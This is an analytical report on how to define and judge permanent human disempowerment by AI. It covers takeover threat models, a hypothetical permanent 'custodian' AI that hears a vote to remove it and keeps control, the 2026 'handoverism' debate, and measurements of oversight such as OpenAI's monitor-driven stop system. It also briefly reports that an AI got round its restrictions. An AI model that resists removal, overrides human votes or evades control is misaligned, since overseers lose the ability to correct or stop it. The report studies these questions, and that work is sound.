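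Greaves argues that these definitions are only as good as their account of potential. One account equates humanity's potential with the value of the best future that is still possible. The dictatorship with the narrow escape hatch leaves that future open, so potential remains at 100 after the takeover, even though expected value falls from 100 to 1.1. Strictly speaking, hardly anything ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. One could count only realistic possibilities, but whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability, so this account would again rely on expected value.

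Another account, which Ord considers, defines humanity's potential as what it could expect to achieve if it acted as well as it could. Suppose the principals of the veto world would regain a free future worth 100 if they all stopped their AI systems together, that there is a 1 per cent chance they ever will, and that the future is otherwise worth 0.1. The expected value of the future is then about 1.1. But a humanity that acted as well as it could would coordinate, so on this account its potential is still 100, and it has lost none of that potential even though the vetoes will probably never be used.

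Greaves rejects this account on the grounds that many scenarios are frightening because nobody expects humanity to behave well. Her example is a permanent global dictatorship. Under this account it would not count as a loss, because the dictator is human and would resign if humanity followed the best possible course. A dictatorship run by AI systems that refused every order would count as a loss, because no human decision could end it. The same miserable future would therefore be a catastrophe if machines imposed it but not if people did.

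The account is still useful for deciding what to do, because it shows the principals how much they could still achieve. Having no way back is also different from having one that nobody takes. Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* describes such futures, in which civilisation neither collapses nor becomes a dystopia but never comes close to what it could have been. According to the essay, it is debatable whether they count as existential catastrophes, but they would be nearly as bad compared with the best possible future. The veto world could be such a future, and a definition that implied that nothing was wrong with it would be a poor guide to what to avoid.

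The remaining option is to identify potential with expected value. Greaves thinks this is the best of the three accounts, but it makes the word "potential" redundant, and she finds it less confusing to refer to expected value directly.

### Whether the loss must be permanent

Bostrom's definition requires permanence, and Ord makes clear that he intends the same. The expected-value test above does not require it. Greaves illustrates the difference by imagining a powerful sadist who creates more people this century than could be expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If the future would otherwise have been worth 100 and the torture subtracts 95, the loss is 95 per cent, which is an existential catastrophe under the expected-value test at either threshold.

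Greaves admits that the case is unrealistic. She would exclude it because the cases people worry about involve losses spread over the whole future. Her preferred definition requires the loss of expected value to be permanent. In one sense the sadist's damage is permanent too, because history from this century onwards will always have been much worse than it might have been. She suggests testing for permanence by looking at the future from each later date onwards. From 2200 on, the future is as good as it would have been without the sadist, so the loss is not permanent.

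A loss can be permanent in this sense even if recovery is possible. If a dictatorship takes over and escape is very unlikely, people can expect every later century to be far worse than it would have been, so the takeover still qualifies as an existential catastrophe.

A long loss of control that people will eventually reverse is harder to classify, and its classification depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Suppose that civilisation will last another million years, that all years under human control are equally valuable, and that years without it are worth nothing. The last assumption gives no value to the lives of people who live well without control, and changing it would change the results.

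| Yearly chance of regaining control | Expected share of the future's value lost |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | More than 99% |

In the first row, people are without control for 10,000 years on average, about twice as long as recorded history, yet the loss is far below both thresholds. If civilisation had only 10,000 years left, the same yearly chance would mean a loss of 63 per cent. Someone who calls the veto world an existential catastrophe therefore also makes a claim about how long civilisation could have lasted.

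### Whose values

All the definitions except extinction need some account of what makes a future good. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that this ties the study of existential risk to one group's values. They think the field's founders took their values from total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being; transhumanism, which hopes for enhanced successors to present-day humans; and strong longtermism, which gives priority to effects on the far future. They cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular view may be right, but consider it risky and undemocratic to rely on one when everyone's fate is at stake.

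Cremer and Kemp's best example is permanent stagnation. If people lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom's scheme would class this as an existential catastrophe, along with nuclear extinction. They expect many people would find this grouping strange.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is worded more neutrally, since "value" refers to whatever people care about. But people who accept it can still disagree about how much value a future has. Suppose a world government permanently bans advanced technology, and two people assess the ban. Both give 100 to a future in which humanity settles the galaxy, but one gives only 1 to a peaceful future on Earth and the other gives it 90. The first would conclude that the ban destroys 99 per cent of the future's value, and the second that it destroys 10 per cent, which is too little to count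 as a catastrophe at either threshold. Cremer and Kemp warn that abstract wording can hide such judgements, and credit Bostrom's definition with at least making its values easy to see and reject.

They also find the definitions too vague for a risk assessment that other researchers could repeat, because the definitions don't specify how large the loss must be or how likely it must be to last. Greaves thinks some vagueness is appropriate because the concept itself has no precise boundary. Both points seem fair. A vague threshold matters little if the loss is 99 per cent, but if it is 60 per cent, two careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

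A further difficulty concerns Ord's plan for humanity to make itself safe first and then work out in a "long reflection" what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp ask how people could know they were safe from existential catastrophe before deciding what would count as one. Ord could reply that people need not agree on the best future to agree that some futures are terrible. Cremer and Kemp concede that this works for extinction but expect much more disagreement about everything else.

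Cremer and Kemp would divide the subject into four fields: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different forms of society, the study of what causes global catastrophes, and the study of what could cause extinction. The last two could proceed more scientifically. This would help with the veto world, because engineers and historians wouldn't have to agree on what a good future is to investigate how long its hospitals would run without AI, or how often rival companies had kept their agreements. But someone would still have to judge how bad a permanent loss of control would be, and Cremer and Kemp leave that to public deliberation among people with different values.

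Another response is to remove value from the definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Scientists who avoid value judgements could use it, and people with different values might find it easier to discuss. Greaves doubts that much would be gained, because people would stop disagreeing about which events are existential catastrophes only to disagree about how bad those events are. She would keep the concept evaluative and encourage separate, more neutral studies of the events most likely to fall under it, such as lock-in through AI.

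Descriptive wording doesn't keep values out of a definition, because somebody has to choose what to describe. Bostrom calls his first two classes of existential catastrophe, extinction and permanent stagnation, purely descriptive, and the other two evaluative. Yet a billion fair and peaceful years of stagnation would count as a catastrophe. Bostrom accepts that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, and could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

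Descriptive terms work better for naming a particular outcome, such as permanent disempowerment, than for defining catastrophe in general. Deciding whether humans could realistically regain control still takes judgement, but the rest is largely a matter of fact. Two people with opposite ideals could agree that permanent disempowerment had happened in the veto world and still disagree completely about how much of the future's value had been lost as a result.

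## Judging a permanent loss of control in which people live well

Many writers treat permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe without arguing that it is one. This is easy to argue if losing control leads to famine, but much harder if people stay rich, healthy and safe for as long as humanity lasts and just never get to decide anything important again.

### From disempowerment to catastrophe

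Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction or something like it. They reason that human flourishing takes a lot of land, energy and raw materials. Institutions that failed to meet basic human needs used to collapse eventually because they relied on people, but AI would end that reliance. AI systems might then outcompete people for scarce resources, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on.

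This could happen slowly, even to people who begin well off. Suppose a household spends 20 per cent of its income on food, housing and energy. Its income grows by 3 per cent a year, but the price of these necessities rises by 6 per cent because AI-run companies bid for the same land and power. After about 56 years, these necessities would take up the household's whole income, even if entertainment and medicine had become almost free.

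The argument seems to establish a risk that prosperity without control would end, not a certainty. Governments already support many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners. But pensioners can vote, and people who had permanently lost control would have no comparable influence. Engineers could build AI systems that care about people even when those people are not useful. Still, even a small yearly chance that institutions stop providing for people would add up over thousands of years.

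For futures in which people stay prosperous, Kulveit and colleagues rely on their separate claim that relative disempowerment is by itself an enormous loss of potential. This is a claim about what makes a future valuable, so no fact about land prices could establish it.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe as a separate question. It divides the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The fifth premise is that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers 95 per cent likely. Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Lowering the sixth to 50 per cent and leaving the others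 unchanged gives 2.7 per cent.

Carlsmith's 95 per cent estimate does not apply to the veto world. It is conditional on his earlier premises, which imply that the AI systems have goals their designers did not intend and took power to pursue them. In the veto world, people gave the systems their jobs, and the systems stop when told.

### A custodian that runs the world well

An AI that governs better than people would is the hardest case for anyone who equates disempowerment with catastrophe. In a hypothetical example, a single AI system called the custodian runs the world's economy, courts and defences. It has ended war and poverty, and people live in good health to 120.

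Some people would welcome such an arrangement. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) interprets an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that he would be content to ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit", once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

The custodian could be revocable or permanent. A revocable custodian returns control if two thirds of adults vote for it, and keeps enough people trained to take over. A permanent custodian listens to the vote, explains why it thinks the voters are mistaken, and keeps control. If nobody ever calls a vote, daily life is the same under both. But only the permanent custodian has permanently disempowered humanity, because people under the revocable one still have a realistic way to regain control.

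If control matters only because it protects people's welfare, the choice between the two depends on what could go wrong. Suppose the future is worth 90 under a good custodian, 10 under a flawed one and 70 if people run the world themselves, and that the custodian has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed. The permanent custodian then has an expected value of

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82

The revocable custodian helps only if people notice the flaw and the flaw has not also affected its willingness to step down. Suppose both are true in half of the bad cases, and that people take back control by mistake in 5 per cent of the good ones. Its expected value is

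0.9 × (0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 70) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10) = 84.1

The right to take back control is worth having here, but it wouldn't be if people mistakenly used it in more than about a sixth of the good cases.

On these figures, even the permanent custodian scores higher than human rule, by 82 to 70. Someone who cares only about welfare would have to call it both permanent disempowerment and an improvement. If the chance of a flaw is above 25 per cent, however, people would do better to stay in charge. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. If she is right, nobody could say with confidence whether the chance was above or below 25 per cent, which is a good reason to refuse an arrangement that people could not reverse.

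### Freedom from another's power

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to the permanent custodian even if nothing ever goes wrong. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but only because the master allows it, and people under the permanent custodian likewise do as they like only because the custodian allows it.

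The revocable custodian is an improvement only if something besides its own goodwill would make it step down. A master who promises to free his slaves whenever they ask is still their master if no court would enforce the promise. For the vote to make people free in Pettit's sense, engineers would have to build the custodian so that it could not refuse the result, or people would have to keep an independent way to enforce it.

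Pettit's idea applies less well to the veto world. Domination requires an agent, and competition, which stops the shipping boards from using their rights, is not an agent. Someone who values control mainly as freedom from domination might therefore object more to a kind custodian than to the veto world, even if people in the veto world were poorer and less safe.

A lack of freedom also has to be very bad to amount to an existential catastrophe. If freedom from domination made up a fifth of the value of a good future, losing it for ever would fall well short of even the 50 per cent threshold in Greaves's test. The custodian's rule would be a catastrophe on this ground alone only if freedom made up more than half of that value. That view is possible but uncomfortable, because it implies that most people in history, who lived under the power of lords, husbands or emperors, missed more than half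 of what makes a life good.

### Correcting moral mistakes

Control also allows people to correct their moral mistakes. If European governments had been able to build a custodian in 1700, they would have checked that it shared their values before approving it, and it might still be administering slavery. People today could be making an equally serious mistake, perhaps about animals or AI systems, and they would approve a custodian that shared it.

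A later generation that recognised the mistake could vote out the revocable custodian, but it would have to persuade the permanent one to change course. That might not be worse, because majorities have often been slow to give up practices that benefited them, and a custodian that considered moral arguments fairly might accept a good one long before two thirds of voters did.

So the need to correct mistakes is a reason to keep an arrangement open to argument, but only sometimes a reason to keep humans in charge of it. It supports human control when people cannot tell whether the custodian rejected an argument because the argument was bad or because the custodian's designers fixed its values too firmly for any argument to change them. It also supports human control if moral progress depends on new people growing up with new views, as MacAskill suggests it may in his essay for Forethought. A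 custodian that consults an unchanged copy of itself before every important decision has no new generation to bring it new views.

### Successors who live well

Other people think it matters little who is in control as long as somebody lives well. Greaves's amended definition of extinction is compatible with this view, since it would count sentient AI systems that replaced humanity as survivors. Some writers go further and welcome the prospect. Teslo quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who believes that "humans exist as an intermediary step" towards AI.

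A milder argument compares humanity to the European aristocracy, which lost much of its relative power in the industrial revolution. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable, and few people today regret the change, because it gave everyone else more say. But the aristocrats kept a share of control as citizens with votes, while people under the permanent custodian would have none. Nobody knows, either, whether AI systems would be conscious, as the commoners who gained power certainly were.

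MacAskill writes in the Forethought essay that if AI disempowered or killed humanity, it would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Anyone who fears an AI takeover for its long-run effects must therefore judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just different. He expects most readers to make that judgement, but he sees no strong reason for someone to feel able to make it while claiming to have no idea whether the long-term future would go better under American or Chinese dominance.

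He thinks that even human extinction involves a comparison of this kind. In his view, another species would more likely than not evolve the ability to rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and if none did, there is roughly an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Treating both chances as one half, somebody else would take humanity's place with a probability of

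0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent

Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and only sometimes whether anyone does.

For AI successors, the comparison may depend mainly on whether they are conscious. Suppose a human civilisation would be worth 100, a civilisation of conscious AI systems 150, and a civilisation of unconscious ones nothing. The AI future then has the higher expected value only if the probability that the systems are conscious is above two thirds. If the probability is 20 per cent, the AI future has an expected value of 30, which is 70 per cent less than the human one. Anyone who gives extra weight to people already alive, whom a takeover might kill, would require a higher probability. None of this counts against the custodian, because people also live well under its rule, and any happiness among AI systems adds to theirs.

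### Governing some things but not everything

People might keep most of what they value without controlling everything. A custodian could enforce a few rules, such as a ban on building rival superintelligences, and leave people to make their own laws and settle their own disputes. They would have far more say than under a custodian that arranged the whole world as it saw fit. They could also correct any moral mistake in their own affairs, though not one built into the custodian's rules.

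Such people would still depend on the custodian not to add more rules, so Pettit's objection would remain unless they could enforce the limits themselves. They would also have given up most of the universe. How much that matters depends on how the value of a future grows with the resources available to it. Suppose people control 1 per cent of the resources they could have had, and the AI does nothing of value with the rest:

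| How value grows with resources | Share of value lost |
|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 99% |
| With the square root | 90% |
| Hardly at all beyond what one planet provides | Almost none |

People who hope humanity will fill the galaxy with good lives should therefore agree with Kulveit and colleagues that losing control would be an enormous loss even if humans prospered, but those who mainly want people to live well in free communities have much less reason to agree.

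### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about "handoverism", the critics' name for the view that people should hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. In a lecture at Harvard that October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." He denied that people agreed this outcome was good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the essay based on the lecture, states that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

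Teslo met the same resignation in San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying. He may be right, but being better than extinction is a low standard. A future worth 20 is far better than extinction, but it has only a fifth of the value of a future worth 100.

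In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they reason that clinging to control would make no sense, and might even be wrong, once AI has proved better than people at work such as curing diseases and averting disasters. They compare handing over authority to using self-driving cars, which people should do once the statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

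Rival executives objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference the same month, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

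Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and he rejected giving up self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposed letting AI govern society but thought letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was clearly desirable in many cases. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports that he complained that his rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios told Newsweek it stood by its original story.

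Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found his reply consistent with all his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

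Amodei's stated principle is close to Pettit's, since it puts self-determination above good results. The comparison with self-driving cars appeals only to results, and that argument works better for cars than for governments. Everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, so people can use statistics to settle whether a car drives well, but they disagree about what a well-governed society is. And a country that regretted its self-driving cars could ban them without changing who governs it.

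Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is harder to maintain than it looks. Nobody in the veto world decided that AI should govern. Boards and ministers handed over planning, then purchasing, then negotiation, each of which AI did better, and by the end the losses from taking any of them back would have been too great. To keep tasks and government apart, someone would have to track how much has been handed over in total and stop at some point, even if automating the next task would save money or lives. Amodei accepts that some automation may need to slow down or stop, particularly when AI systems build their successors without enough human supervision.

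His rivals face the same problem, because "human control" could describe a world in which people hold only formal rights. Five days after the Axios story, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would address one cause of the veto world's predicament, since people can more easily replace an AI system that is not too far ahead of them. The limit would need to bind every company, for the same reason that one shipping board cannot stop its AI alone.

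Mowshowitz thinks that no company has a workable plan. He considers every alternative to a handover worse, except not building superintelligent AI at all. That would keep people in control but give up whatever good a custodian could do. By the figures above, someone who cares only about welfare should accept that loss if the chance of a flawed custodian is more than one in four, while someone who agrees with Pettit might accept it even if the custodian were certain to be flawless.

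## Reading present measurements and expert surveys

An investigator visiting a pensions ministry today could measure how often officials override the AI system, how long they have for each decision, whether they could do the work without the system, and how fast they could stop it. These are partial measures, because nobody can measure humanity's control over civilisation directly.

### Measuring control inside an organisation

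An override rate by itself doesn't show what share of a system's mistakes its overseers catch. Suppose an official reviews 1,000 of the system's decisions a week and overrides 20. The system may have made about 20 mistakes, or it may have made 200, of which she caught a tenth. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending overseers decisions they ought to reject and seeing how many they approve. If the official catches 45 of 50 planted errors, her 20 overrides point to about 22 real mistakes a week. If she catches only 5, they point to about 200, and her review is a weak check on the system. Both estimates assume that she never overrides a correct decision and that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

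Lack of time helps explain the result. In a 40-hour week, she has 2.4 minutes for each of 1,000 decisions. If a file takes 15 minutes to read, she can read 160 and has to take the other 840 on trust. She is then in the position of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal, whatever powers the rules give her.

One weakness of planted errors, which a reader raised in reply to the proposal, is that testers will mostly plant the kinds of error they expect. Oversight can also fail after someone spots a mistake, because an official keeps quiet for fear of liability or the ministry takes months to act on a warning.

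To learn whether its officials could pay pensions without its AI system, a ministry has to switch the system off for a while. A short drill would overstate their ability, since staff can work overtime for a week and put off difficult cases. If they paid 95 per cent of pensions on time in a one-week drill and 60 per cent in a three-month drill, the three-month figure would be the better guide to whether the ministry could stop using the system permanently.

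Figures on how much people use AI are easier to collect but are a weaker measure of control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who write all their code with AI are not necessarily disempowered. It suggests also asking how well people can predict what a system will do, since a remote control for the universe gives little power to someone who doesn't know what the buttons do. A minister who uses AI for everything but can foresee how it will apply a new pension rule may have more control than one who rarely uses it and can't predict what it will do.

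Moon and Boudreaux want tests of this kind to become routine. They write that existing AI evaluations cover capabilities, safety and alignment, but not AI's structural effects on human decision-making. They propose "agency evaluations", benchmarks that would measure when an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes which options reach decision-makers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology could then treat the make-up of coalitions as a measurable risk, alongside reliability and security.

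They also recommend tracking these measures over many years, because in gradual disempowerment no single change looks catastrophic. If people's share of the deciding votes in a ministry fell by 3 per cent a year, no annual report would look alarming, but the share would halve in about 23 years.

Their last recommendation is that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. Such a test comes closest to measuring the chance of recovery. But organisations that pass individually may not be able to recover at the same time. Ten hospitals that each need 50 radiologists could all pass by counting on the same 50 retirees, but they would need 500 if they all had to stop their AI systems in the same month.

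### Stopping a model and doing without one

AI companies can already measure how long it takes to stop their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release. For research, the company has built a central system that tracks every job using its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, named after that system, the models stop producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

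凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the 35-second delay. Monitoring models watch the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a reason to stop the job, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. The delay occurs because permissions stay in temporary storage briefly, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all such requests until the service is back.

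The 35 seconds begin only once someone or something decides to stop the job. If staff take 20 minutes to decide what an alert means, the 35 seconds are about 3 per cent of the total time. An alert may also fail to prompt a stop. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that OpenAI had reason to revise its procedures because one AI had got round its restrictions and an alert had not led to the expected stop.

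Even so, this is real practical control, and a better off switch than most of the veto world's principals would need. OpenAI can use it because little depends on a research job. Halting an experiment loses the company time and computing, but the researchers can start it again the next day. Refusing all requests whenever the control system fails is a safe default for an experiment, but it would cause a blackout in an AI-run power grid.

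A society that wanted to stop using AI would therefore need a different measurement, the time it would take to replace the AI. Suppose hospitals used a model to read all their scans. The company could switch the model off in 35 seconds, but if the hospitals had stopped training radiologists, they might need ten years to replace it, however fast the shutdown was.

Governments can stop some systems too. According to Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. So at least one state still had practical control over who could use a leading model. But the order covered only those two models, and customers who lost access could turn to others, so it didn't test whether a country could manage without AI.

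### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects individual users' control over their lives. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study comes partly from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of its four authors had also worked with Kulveit on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

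They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

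| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions against her own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

In the worst cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives and intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, sent Claude's text almost word for word and came back for the next message. Some later regretted sending the messages and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

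These rates are low, but many people use chatbots. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. The potential for harm was concentrated in personal matters, with about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle having moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

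The grading is less exact than the percentages make it look. Over 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade, but on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level in every case except the severe ones. The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

Two other findings are relevant to whether people would notice a problem. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Among conversations on which users left feedback, these conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but a change in who leaves feedback could explain the increase.

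None of this measures collective control. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. A citizen of the veto world who knew exactly why the shipping board could not stop its AI, and who wrote to the board to object, would count as fully empowered even though she had no influence over the company. Sharma and colleagues describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they measured.

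Individual harms could still add up to a collective one. If chatbots misled 48,000 people a day in the same direction, the effect on a close election could be large, though misleading them in 48,000 different directions might change little. Sharma and colleagues suggest that collective harm could also arise through work. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their output strays from what their human members value, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing part of it.

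### Losing a skill

In a Polish clinical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues measured the loss of a skill at four centres that had started using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those still performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

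The fall of 6 percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate, and a missed adenoma matters a great deal to the patient. But doctors were not randomly assigned to work with AI, so other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the fall. Allowing for chance alone, the true fall could be from about 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Not every lost skill reduces control. Sharma and colleagues do not think someone is disempowered if she can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. Spotting adenomas is different because a hospital would need the skill if it switched its AI off. Judging by the Polish figures, its doctors would then be worse at spotting adenomas than before the AI arrived, but the hospital could manage. The doctors had kept most of their skill, and their managers could require them to work regularly without AI. The study did not follow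 them long enough to show whether practice would restore what they had lost, so it provides no evidence that the loss is permanent, even for these doctors.

### Feedback between people and chatbots

A study that looks for changes in a whole population comes closer to the collective question. Besides proving that feedback between people and an AI system can leave a whole group certain of something false, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* looks for signs of this feedback in simulations and in real conversations. In its mathematical model, the feedback is strong enough to mislead the group if

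(*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> > 1

where *N* is the number of people plus the AI, λ<sub>1</sub> is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ<sub>2</sub> is the weight each person gives to the AI's. When the left-hand side was 0.9, simulated groups converged on the truth. When it was 1.1, all 15 settled on a false answer.

With 10,000 people, weights only slightly above 0.01 would be enough. But the paper notes that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows, so the danger may be easier to avoid than this low threshold suggests. For example, a poll of millions may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends.

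The paper then replaced the equations with language models. A hundred copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each held an opinion on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model, which had formed its view from theirs. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one case they started out divided, with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9.

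This shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary language, but the set-up favoured it. The instructions specified how far the models should trust the authority, and the models received no new facts that could have corrected them. A hundred copies of one model may also agree more readily than a hundred people.

The evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models over a year through a third-party website. The paper measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely unrelated). It then looked for sudden bends in the trend on the days when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change smoothly, so a bend on such a day suggests that the new version caused it.

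On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches, but the other results were mixed. Over the whole year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and leaves the cause of the drops uncertain. A new version might be better at certain jobs and so attract more messages about them. The paper suggests a randomised experiment that could settle this, in which a browser extension alters the answers some users get.

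Even if the feedback is real, people who type a narrower range of ideas into a chatbot may not have come to believe the same things. If they have, they could still vote, strike or switch systems off, and might agree to do so more easily. The paper defines lock-in as irreversible, but a decline in diversity over twelve months doesn't show that the loss is permanent. Here too, showing permanence would require evidence that something prevents diversity from recovering.

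### What experts were asked

Since direct measurements provide so little evidence about permanence, writers often turn to surveys. The best known is run by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, the group questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

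The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Reports sometimes confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives the median, 5 per cent, as the mean. It also quotes a more informative finding: between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance above 10 per cent.

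Another group of respondents answered a narrower question, about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question. One person could not consistently give both answers. If AI advances lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment in 5 of 100 equally likely futures, then human inability to control AI can be the cause in at most 5. Some of those 5 may have another cause, such as a dictator whose AI obeys him perfectly.

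Different people answered the two questions, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so two large groups should have had similar opinions, and the wording most likely changed the answers. Naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, and psychologists have long known that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Many people also answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10. A difference of five percentage points in surveys like this is therefore unreliable.

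The 2022 survey produced the same two medians. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions in the two years as nearly identical, so the effect of the wording is unlikely to be a fluke. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* of October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers appear to be the latest published, and they predate three years of rapid progress in AI.

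Who answers a survey affects the result even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the general question to people attending a talk at Harvard, whose mean answer before the talk was 50.5 per cent. The paper attributes the gap from the earlier survey partly to attendees of such events already being worried, and partly to changes in the question and the two years of progress between the surveys.

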